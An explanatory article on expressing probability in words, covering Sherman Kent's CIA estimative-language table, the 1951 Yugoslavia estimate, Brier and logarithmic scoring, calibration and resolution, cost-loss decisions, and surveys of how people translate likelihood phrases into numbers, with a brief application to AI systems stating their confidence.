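# Communicating probability in words: lessons from weather forecasting and intelligence analysis for AI systems

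## The problem of putting odds into words

Most forecasts and expert advice express probability in words, such as when rain is "likely" or an operation carries "a slight risk". These phrases are called likelihood words or verbal probabilities, and intelligence analysts call them words of estimative probability. A speaker may mean one number and a listener may understand another, and neither notices because the sentence makes sense either way. Psychologists have measured this gap in experiments. Intelligence agencies and other official bodies have tried to close it with likelihood scales, which tie each permitted word to a range of numbers.

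The standard illustration comes from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1950 and chaired its Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. The Board produced National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which gave policymakers the coordinated view of the US intelligence agencies. Kent's 1964 paper *Words of Estimative Probability* revisits NIE 29-51, a March 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. The estimate's key judgment was that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

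A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to his fellow Board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording. Each had a somewhat different figure in mind. The lowest was 20 to 80, a one-in-five chance of attack, and the highest was 80 to 20.

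Kent was more shaken by what the Board members told him than by the State Department's misreading. They had worked over the text together and agreed on a phrase without agreeing on a judgment. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the others were any better.

The surrounding documents make the confusion easier to understand. The full conclusion, reproduced in the CIA's briefing paper *Yugoslavia* (May 1951), gave three ways the Kremlin might be reasoning. It might expect a satellite attack to succeed without Western intervention, expect the West to make the operation costly, or be ready for general war and attack regardless. The estimate left all three open, so a reader could find support in it for almost any odds. The wording had also changed during drafting. In the draft of 13 February, the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked";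 in the CIA's revision dated 20 February, it is "a serious possibility". Neither draft contains a number, so nobody can tell whether the odds had risen that week or only the wording had changed. In May, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) repeated the phrase and added that recent developments gave it "added emphasis". A reader who had taken the phrase to mean 65% could not tell whether to raise that to 75%. By Kent's account, he already knew by then that his colleagues disagreed about what the phrase meant.

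Kent was writing from memory, thirteen years later, about the odds a handful of people recalled having in mind. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay in the CIA's journal, provides firmer evidence from questionnaires completed by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Only about half of each group gave "serious possibility" a probability within ten percentage points of that group's most common answer. Unlike in the 1951 misunderstanding, the policy officers' figure was higher than the analysts', with most common answers of 70% and 60% respectively.

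### Kent's statements and his table

Kent began his diagnosis with the example of a briefing officer pointing at a map. The officer first says that there is a new airfield at this spot and that its longest runway is 10,000 feet. This is as close as intelligence gets to a statement of fact. Next the officer says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. This is a judgment about something knowable. Somebody knows the answer, but the officer has only circumstantial evidence, such as the fact that every aircraft on the field is military, and can be perhaps 90 percent sure. Finally the officer says that the other side may lengthen the runways. Kent called this an estimate of the literally unknowable, because the other side may not have decided yet. He thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing consist largely of judgments and estimates, since rivals take the most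 care to hide what one most wants to know about them.

Judgments and estimates both need a qualifier, and Kent wanted the qualifiers to have fixed meanings. He worked with Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board with a passion for semantics. They first listed eleven phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and even where it could, readers would not have told all eleven phrases apart. They then started again from the numbers and used only five steps. The table below follows the copy in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a collection of Kent's essays. The last column shows the range calculated from each margin.

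| Kent's term | Central figure | Give or take about | Range implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | 100% | none | 100% |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | none | 0% |

The ranges do not cover the whole scale. An analyst who believes that something has a 15% chance has no word for it, since "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%. There is a smaller gap between 60 and 63%, and no term covers a 1% chance. Kent wrote "give or take about", so he did not mean the edges to be exact, but the gap between 12 and 20%, which includes the chance of rolling a six, is too wide for rounding to explain.

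Kent's own explanations also don't quite agree with the table. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", whose row has 30%, but his note directly under the table says "unlikely" means odds of about three to one against, which is 25%. The note also defines "almost certain ... not" as a chance of 5% or less, while the table's row goes up to 12%. These slips are small, and 25% is within the 20–40% band, but Kent had thought hard about these words and made the slips on the page where he was defining them. The intelligence officers in Wark's survey most often put "unlikely" at 20%, so a single issue of a journal gave three different central figures for the word.

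Kent also saw that a correct word could mislead by its tone. A 30% chance of something terrible is important news, but an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. Kent's only remedy was to use a few more words.

Combining qualifiers caused another difficulty. The table listed both "we believe" and "likely" among its synonyms for 75%. If both carry odds, "we believe it likely" means 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, when the writer almost certainly meant 75% and added "we believe" only out of modesty. Kent ruled that "likely" gives the odds and "we believe" does not change them.

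### The word "possible"

Kent's first rule, which he and Foster settled before they drew up the table, was that nobody may modify the word "possible". This ruled out "just possible", "a distinct possibility" and, above all, "a serious possibility". Kent reserved the bare word for something important that is neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. His example was a race with ten horses at the gate. It is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs. This is true but useless to a bettor, who would learn a great deal from the odds against the three-legged horse. "Serious possibility" is confusing because "serious" hints at the odds when "possibility" is meant to show that the analyst cannot estimate them.

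Kent knew that this rule conflicted with ordinary usage. In conversation, "possible" often means a low probability, under 40 or 30 or 20%. Elsewhere in intelligence, military attachés graded their reports on a numbered scale with "possibly true" in the middle, and photo-interpreters called a function "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the alternatives, which is close to Kent's "probable".

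Another, deeper objection is that people can always give odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, illustrate this with an urn. Suppose you can win a prize either if a certain foreign leader falls from power by the end of the year or if someone draws a red marble from an urn that holds 30 red and 70 black. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's chance of falling is at most 30%. Your probability is the share of red marbles at which you would no longer care which bet you got, however thin the evidence behind it.

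This works, but it measures the analyst's belief, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out. Kent reserved "possible" for cases where evidence was lacking, and this method cannot supply that evidence. Kent himself did not keep strictly to that category. He allowed that the Yugoslav estimate might have concerned something unknowable, since the Soviets might not yet have decided, but he had still given odds of 65 to 35 when asked.

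### Poets and mathematicians

Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the project. He disparagingly called them "poets" and called his own side "mathematicians". *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) records an exchange with one of them, R. Jack Smith, who complained that all these 2-to-1 chances were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet.

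One of the poets told Kent that he was really a sociologist, giving language a bogus precision through artificial definitions. The poets also defended phrases such as "may well". In the sentence "Khrushchev may well have had such and such in the back of his mind," they said, nobody could have the evidence to write "probably", yet removing "well" would lose something. Kent agreed, and said it would lose a hint of odds that the writer wants the reader to pick up but doesn't want to have to defend. He thought "serious possibility" attracted writers for the same reason, since it sounds definite but commits them to very little.

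The poets' best argument was that there are probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers will miss the distinctions a mathematician has worked to make. A writer who conveys the general drift may therefore get through to them when a more precise writer may not. Kent agreed that this was true and deplored it, but he had no further answer. In 1964 he could hardly have had one, because it takes experiments to find out whether readers adopt a definition they are given. The argument applies more strongly to words than to numbers, however, since a reader can more easily miss that "probable" has an official meaning than miss "65 percent". Kent had noticed that odds could be expressed in either form, but he kept to words for the estimates.

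A few offices pasted Kent's table on their walls, and some officials laughed at it. Kent soon dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary and began persuading colleagues one at a time. The military were more receptive. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency printed the table inside the covers of its estimates and, in January 1976, began putting percentages into some of its reports. Samuel Wilson, who was the agency's director later that year, recalled the reasoning that if the weatherman could use numbers, so could an intelligence analyst. Each percentage came with a letter, A, B or C, for the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency surveyed 750 readers and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, though keener readers may well have been more likely to reply. Few had any use for the letters, which the agency dropped that July.

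The percentages also fell out of use, probably within a few years. Their sponsors left office, and Don Mathis, an analyst who had worked with them, blamed poor training and a failure to track how often the judgments were right. In 1982 a senior intelligence officer wrote that the poets were back on top. The argument continues. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds that experts are still reluctant to be explicit, and that some weather forecasters would rather stop giving percentages for rain. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief while Tulsi Gabbard was Director of National Intelligence, argues for a new American scale.

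### Likelihood, confidence and the checking of forecasts

The percentages and letters of 1976 measured different things. The percentage was a likelihood, which is how probable the speaker judges an event or statement to be, as in "There's a 70% chance the train will be late." The letter was a rough form of analytic confidence, which is how sound the speaker judges the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood to be. Suppose a mechanic who has had your car on the lift says there is a 70% chance the brakes will fail inspection, and a neighbour who heard them squeal from across the street says the same. You would give the mechanic's estimate more weight because it rests on better evidence. One can also have complete confidence in a likelihood of only 50%, as with heads on the toss of a fair coin.

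A National Intelligence University paper that the US government released in 2024 points out that Kent's essay never discusses confidence in this sense. The paper also shows that probability and confidence are not wholly independent. An analyst can reasonably write "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly will invade" with low confidence makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

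Mixing up likelihood and confidence can confuse decision-makers. In the spring of 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him figures from 30 or 40% up to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who retell the episode, recommend that analysts give one number for the likelihood and then say separately how far new information might move it. Decision-makers can use that second judgement to decide whether to seek more information. The neighbour's 70% might drop to 10% after a look under the car, while the mechanic's would hardly move, so an inspection is worth paying for only in the neighbour's case.

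Whether a person's probabilities are any good is a further matter, and it takes many of them to find out. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Say you often leave the house "70% sure" that you locked the door. If you went back to check on a hundred such days and found it locked on about seventy, you would be well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone is cheap, though. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can say "30%" every morning for years, be perfectly calibrated, and help nobody decide about an umbrella. What that forecaster lacks is resolution, the extent to which the probabilities separate the days that turn out wet from the days that turn out dry. (Both quantities have exact formulas, which belong with the scoring of forecasts.)

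Verification is the routine comparison of past forecasts with what happened. "Serious possibility" fails worst here, because verification needs forecasts definite enough to compare with outcomes. Yugoslavia's neighbours did not attack in 1951, but that does not refute Kent's 65%, since things with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time. Someone could check a hundred judgments at 65% against how often the events happened, but not a hundred judgments of "serious possibility", each of which could mean anything from 20 to 80%.

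### Where the message fails

A message about odds can go wrong in the speaker's judgment, the choice of word, or the reader's interpretation. The Yugoslav estimate went wrong in all three. The Board members' judgments ran from 20 to 80%, so most of them must have been some way off the figure the evidence best supported. The wording hid this spread and didn't match any particular member's figure. The State Department then took the wording to mean much lower odds than Kent had intended.

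In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) draws a similar distinction between a forecast's consistency (whether it matches the forecaster's own judgment), its quality (whether it matches what happened) and its value (whether it benefits people who use it to make decisions). CAWCR's guide for forecasters, *Forecast Verification*, explains that a forecast is consistent if it reflects the forecaster's best judgment given what they know, so a perfectly consistent forecast can still be poor. A forecast's value depends on how readers interpret it, which Murphy does not list separately.

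These failures need different remedies. Verification and practice can improve judgment, but they won't help a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean "no". A likelihood scale can make word choice more consistent, but it helps readers only if they know the scale and use it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that organisations' scales vary greatly and that only a few have been tested empirically. One failure can also hide another. Suppose that events an overconfident analyst considers 65% likely happen only 40% of the time, and that a reader habitually takes the analyst's word for 65% to mean 40%. The reader gets the right number by luck, and teaching them the official scale would make their estimate less accurate.

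An AI system that tells a user how sure it is of its own answer can fail in the same three ways: its estimate may be wrong, its words may not match its estimate, and the user may take the words to mean something else. It also learned those words largely from human writing, where the same phrase can mean 20% in one text and 80% in another.

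## How probability forecasts are scored

Meteorologists had argued about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century before Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). A forecaster who knows the grading system can choose forecasts to get the best score instead of basing them on the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposed a score that removes the incentive to do it.

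To compute the Brier score, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the result, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the figures in the 1950 paper run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on ten days and it rains on eight of them. On ten other days the forecast is 20% and it rains on two. Each rainy day in the 80% group scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each dry day scores 0.8² = 0.64, so the group averages (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The 20% group also averages 0.16 by symmetry, so the forecaster scores 0.16 overall. A colleague who forecasts 50% every day scores 0.25, since the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 whether it rains or not.

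### Why honesty pays

Suppose you believe the chance of rain is q and you announce p. You expect to pay (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which comes to

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Your choice of p doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q, so you get the best expected score by reporting the probability you believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The proof also shows that if q is the right probability, reporting p instead worsens your score by (p − q)² on average.

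Without the square, the rule rewards exaggeration. If the penalty is simply the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes the chance of rain is 80% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Announcing 100% instead lowers it to 0.20. Anyone who thinks rain is even slightly more likely than not minimizes their expected penalty by claiming to be certain. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write that the closely related linear score has "intuitive appeal" but is also improper.

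The main strictly proper alternative to Brier's rule is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The two rules differ most on false certainty. If it stays dry after an 80% forecast of rain, the Brier penalty is 0.64 and the logarithmic penalty is 1.61. After a 99% forecast, the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61, and after a 100% forecast, they are 1 and infinity. If an analyst calls an event "impossible", which Kent's table sets at 0%, and it happens, the analyst's average logarithmic penalty becomes infinite, however long the record. Whether that is too harsh depends on how much damage a false "impossible" does.

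Counting how often the forecast fell on the wrong side of 50% is also proper, but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 51% gets the same score for reporting 99% as for reporting 51%.

Weather services often report a skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. The forecaster in the example has a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36 against the colleague who always says 50%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed that the gain from hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

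### Splitting the score

A single number can't tell a forecaster what to fix. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Calculating them starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability and finding how often the event happened in each group. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and forecasters can't change it. The name "reliability" is misleading because lower values are better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues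 call this term miscalibration.

In the example, rain fell on half the days, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reliability is zero. The groups' frequencies, 80% and 20%, each differ from the overall 50% by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. This is the whole difference between this forecaster's score of 0.16 and the colleague's 0.25. The table adds three more forecasters who sort the same twenty days into the same two groups but label them differently.

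| Forecast for the wetter ten days / the drier ten | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The forecaster in the last row gets everything backwards and scores far worse than the one who says 50% every day. But anyone who noticed the pattern could swap the labels and have the best forecasts in the table. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle, but it can't supply resolution. Relabelling therefore wouldn't help the forecaster who always says 50%.

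Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this idea to derive Murphy's terms in a few lines. It replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its group and scores the result. Reliability is how much this correction lowers the original score. Resolution is how much lower the corrected score is than the score of a constant forecast of the overall frequency, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score. For the forecaster who said 100% and 0%, reliability is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, resolution is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and uncertainty is 0.25.

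Scores from different places shouldn't be compared directly, because the uncertainty term depends on how often the event happens in each place. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who says "2%" every day scores about 0.02 without being able to tell wet days from dry ones. Scores under different rules can't be compared directly either. For the same solar flares, analysed in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the uncertainty term is 0.211 under the Brier score and 0.614 under the logarithmic score.

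### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, and perfectly calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. The forecaster's points at 20% and 80% and the colleague's single point at 50% all do. Since the diagonal doesn't distinguish the two, it helps to add a horizontal line at the overall frequency of rain. A point's distance from the diagonal contributes to reliability, and its distance from the horizontal line contributes to resolution.

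An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal. The forecaster who said 0% and 100%, for example, has points at heights of 20% and 80%. An underconfident forecaster's curve is steeper. If the whole curve is below the diagonal, the forecaster overstates the chance of the event. This happened in a table of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, where it rained only half the time after forecasts of 80% or more. Diagrams usually come with a bar chart of how often the forecaster used each probability. Without it, readers can't tell a point based on three forecasts from one based on three hundred.

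When forecasts take many different values, they have to be sorted into bins before they can be plotted, and the choice of bins can change the picture. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three curves look drastically different. They propose a method that determines the bins from the data. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and, wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises, merges neighbouring forecasts and averages their outcomes until the curve never goes down. For one forecasting system at Niamey, this put all forecasts from about 40% to 81% into a single bin, in which it rained 48% of the time.

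### What a word costs

A likelihood word is also a bin, since it puts different probabilities under one label. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster has equal numbers of days with a 60% and an 80% chance of rain, and calls rain "likely" on all of them, which the reader takes to mean 70%. The numerical forecasts would score 0.24 on the 60% days and 0.16 on the 80% days, for an average of 0.20. It rains on 70% of the days overall, so the reader's 70% forecast scores 0.21. This is worse by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 difference between 70% and each true probability.

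*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) works out this loss in general. If the forecasts are calibrated and the reader takes a category to mean its average, the loss equals the variance of the probabilities inside the category. Kent's "probable" covers 63 to 87%, and if an analyst's judgments spread evenly over that range, the loss is only about 0.005. The loss becomes large only with very few categories. When Stephenson and colleagues sorted 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures into bins, the score of 0.19 worsened by up to a quarter with the smallest numbers of bins.

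Misreading is a bigger danger. If the forecaster says "likely" on the days with an 80% chance of rain and the reader takes it to mean 65%, the formula from the proof shows that the reader's score worsens by (0.80 − 0.65)² = 0.0225, from 0.16 to 0.1825. If the reader also takes the word for 20% to mean 35%, the same loss applies to all twenty days and cancels a quarter of the forecaster's resolution. Because the error is squared, large misreadings do much more harm than small ones. When one person means 80% by a phrase and another takes it to mean 20%, as two members of Kent's Board might have done, the score worsens by 0.36, four times the forecasts' resolution.

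The 65% here is an assumption. We can use a scoring rule to calculate the loss from any misreading once we know what probability the reader inferred, but finding that probability takes experiments on readers.

### When a misreading changes the decision

The Brier score penalizes hearing 65% instead of 80% by the same amount whatever the reader uses the forecast for, though in practice the error might be harmless or ruinous. Meteorologists study this with the cost-loss model. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson presents the model partly as an answer to people who think probabilities are useless for yes-or-no decisions.

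Suppose a builder can cover a site for $700, and rain would do $1,000 of damage if the site were uncovered. Leaving it uncovered costs, on average, $1,000 times the probability of rain. The builder should therefore cover the site when that probability exceeds 700/1,000, or 70%. In general, protection is worth paying for when the probability of damage exceeds the cost of protection divided by the cost of the damage.

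On a day with an 80% chance of rain, covering costs $700 and not covering costs $800 on average, so the builder should cover. A builder who hears 65% expects to lose only $650 by not covering, and leaves the site open. Over the twenty days, the builder who hears the right numbers pays $7,000 to cover the site on the ten wetter days and loses $2,000 to damage on the two rainy days among the others, for a total of $9,000. The builder who hears 65% never covers and loses $10,000, the same as someone who gets no forecast and knows only that it rains half the time. The misreading therefore makes the forecasts worthless to this builder, though the loss looked moderate by the Brier score.

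The same misreading does not affect a user with a much lower threshold. Richardson collects cost-loss ratios from real decisions, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.03 for drying raisins. A road manager with a threshold of 12.5% will send out the lorries whether the forecast chance is 65% or 80%. The manager needs precision near 12.5%, because the lorries should go out at 15%, for which Kent's table has no word, but stay in at 7%, which Kent assigned to "almost certainly not".

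The cost-loss model also shows what the Brier penalty measures. In the example, only users with thresholds between 65% and 80% make the wrong decision, and each loses the difference between 80% and their own threshold, as a share of the potential loss. If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average loss is 0.01125, half the Brier penalty of 0.0225. Similarly, Richardson shows that the Brier skill score equals the forecasts' overall value to an evenly spread population of users. Real users probably aren't evenly spread, since most known cost-loss ratios are low. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, Richardson reports a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but the users best placed to benefit got around 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

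A forecaster who says only "rain" or "no rain" has therefore picked one threshold for everybody. In Richardson's example, a single yes-or-no rain forecast did not help users with cost-loss ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probabilities helped a much wider range of people. The model assumes that users can measure their losses in money and care only about the long-run average. Someone who could survive the loss only once should take precautions at a lower probability than the ratio suggests.

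### Scoring forecasts made in words

These formulas require numerical probabilities, so anyone scoring a forecast that uses a word such as "likely" must first convert the word to a number. There are several ways to do this.

The simplest way to score a probability word is to replace it with the central figure from an official scale, so that every "probable" counts as 75%. This assumes that the writer followed the scale, and it penalizes the writer for the scale's coarseness. It can also reward the writer for departing from the scale. Under the Brier score, a writer limited to a few fixed numbers does best by choosing the one nearest to what they believe. Kent's "probable" is 75% and "almost certain" is 93%, so an analyst who believes 85% can expect a better score by writing "almost certain", although 85% falls inside Kent's range for "probable". Putting the scale's boundaries halfway between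 its central figures would remove this incentive.

With a more lenient method, the scorer checks whether "probable" events happened between 63 and 87% of the time. This doesn't require assuming that the writer meant exactly 75%, but it can judge only a batch of forecasts, and it gives no credit for being able to tell a 65% chance from an 85% one. Letting writers choose their own ranges doesn't solve this either. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that no real-valued strictly proper score exists for forecasts given as a lower and an upper probability, so Brier's guarantee of honesty does not carry over to ranges.

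The remaining option is to ask readers. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, took 237 predictions from 14 published documents on international politics. Experienced readers estimated the probability each document gave to each event, setting aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened. This was hard because the events were often described as vaguely as their probabilities. One document predicted that Tehran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme, and a negotiated settlement might or might not count as that. When two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time.

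These scores measure the writer and the readers together, so a good analyst whose wording readers misinterpret will look like a bad one. Averaging the readers' estimates also hides their disagreement. Three readers put the chance that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq at 70, 50 and 30%. If this had clearly happened, their average estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25, while their individual scores would have averaged about 0.28. Hindsight may also have biased the readers, who had already seen how most of the events turned out, but calibration was about the same for three documents they read before the outcomes were known.

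Lehner and colleagues also reported the mean absolute error, the improper scoring rule described earlier in this section. They observe that a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose published forecasts are all near 75% can't expect an error below about 0.37. The same forecaster could expect an error of 0.25 by claiming certainty every time, so an agency that graded its writers this way would reward them for exaggerating. *A comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) nonetheless applied their method to compare expert reports with a prediction market without making the experts write in numbers.

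### How many forecasts are enough

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often see rain on seven or nine of ten 80% days instead of eight, and sometimes on six or ten. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) adds bars to the diagram that show how much a reliable forecaster's points would vary by chance, based on repeated simulations of the outcomes. With ten forecasts at 80%, the bar would stretch from roughly 60 to 100%.

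The average score also varies by chance. Each forecast in the example has an 80% chance of scoring 0.04 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.64, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. Dividing this by the square root of the number of forecasts gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the average. The table's figures are for a calibrated forecaster who uses 80% and 20% equally often and forecasts independent events.

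| | 20 forecasts | 500 forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error of the Brier score of 0.16 | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| Standard error of the rain frequency on 80% days | 13 points | 2.5 points |
| Standard error of the 0.0225 lost by misreading | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Average reliability penalty from luck alone | 0.016 | 0.0006 |

After twenty forecasts, this forecaster's score will usually be between 0.07 and 0.25, and a score near the upper end looks the same as that of the colleague who always says 50%. After 500, it will usually be between 0.14 and 0.18. The misreading's effect on the score is smaller than its standard error at twenty forecasts and about four times its standard error at 500. Detecting the 0.01 lost by calling both 60% and 80% "likely" would take over 300 forecasts, even with both versions scored on the same days.

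The last row of the table shows the risk of correcting a forecaster based on a short record. With ten days in each group, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem miscalibrated by 0.016 on average, and correcting for that would only fit the labels to chance. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the general point that splitting a score from a sample into components overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

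Forecasts of rare events require longer records to evaluate. In *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino found in simulations that it takes a few hundred forecasts of an infrequent event just to establish that the forecaster has any skill. The number needed can't always be calculated from theory, because outcomes are often correlated. Five hundred forecasts about a single war might provide no more information than a few dozen about unrelated events, and someone would have to estimate the strength of the correlation from the record itself.

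## Studies of the numbers people attach to likelihood words

The simplest way to find out what number a reader takes from a likelihood word is a translation study, which asks people to give a probability for each word in a list. Lichtenstein and Newman's *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (1967), an early example, had 188 people translate 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than the 21% that would mirror it.

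*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) tabulated the average numbers given to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought this might make the words suitable for an official code. They also found that adding "very" to a word roughly halves its distance from the end of the scale, and that a negated word is roughly half as far from its end of the scale as the original is from the other end. "Quite likely" is 21 points short of 100%, so "quite unlikely" should be about 10.5 points above zero, which is almost exactly what Lichtenstein and Newman found.

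Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) is a much larger dataset. Over 5,000 people took an online quiz that showed them 19 phrases in random order, and they gave a number for each. The table shows nine of the phrases, with figures that Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from 5,174 people's answers. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically fall from the mean, and the last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

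| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 94.0% | 5.8 | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 85.3% | 10.9 | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 72.6% | 10.3 | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 71.4% | 12.0 | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0% | 20.5 | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50.0% | 3.7 | 50% | 50–50% |
| Might happen | 40.0% | 17.7 | 40% | 15–60% |
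| Unlikely | 19.0% | 11.3 | 20% | 5–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 9.2% | 12.4 | 5% | 1–20% |

The halving rule still works fairly well 36 years later. From the mean for "likely" it predicts 86% for "highly likely", and from the mean for "unlikely" it predicts 9.5% for "highly unlikely". Both predictions are within about a point of the means people gave. The rule is less accurate for "unlikely", predicting 14% when the mean was 19%.

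We can use the standard deviations to estimate how much this disagreement reduces accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated writer and a reader each use "likely" the way a randomly chosen respondent did. The average squared difference between their numbers is then twice the variance, or 2 × 0.103² = 0.021. This worsens the Brier score about as much as hearing 65% when the forecaster meant 80%. For "realistic possibility" the loss is 0.084, which would cancel nearly all of the 0.09 resolution of the forecaster who sorted days into 80% and 20%.

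These people chose to take a quiz about probability words, and most were well-educated native English speakers, so the general public may well agree less. Some also seem to have misread the question. "Highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation than "remote chance" (9.9), although the two phrases have the same median and the same middle 80% of answers. Kucharski suspects that a few people read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and excludes such extreme answers from the main analysis, but Thimons's figures include them. Many answers also seem to be rounded, since Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five.

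### Stable averages, scattered readers

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles from 1967 to 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people, and calculated the average probability people gave for each of 35 expressions. The averages are spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". Vogel and colleagues conclude that there is a consensus across studies, but that seems too strong, because their statistical test found that the studies' averages for 29 of the 35 expressions differed by more than sampling error would explain.

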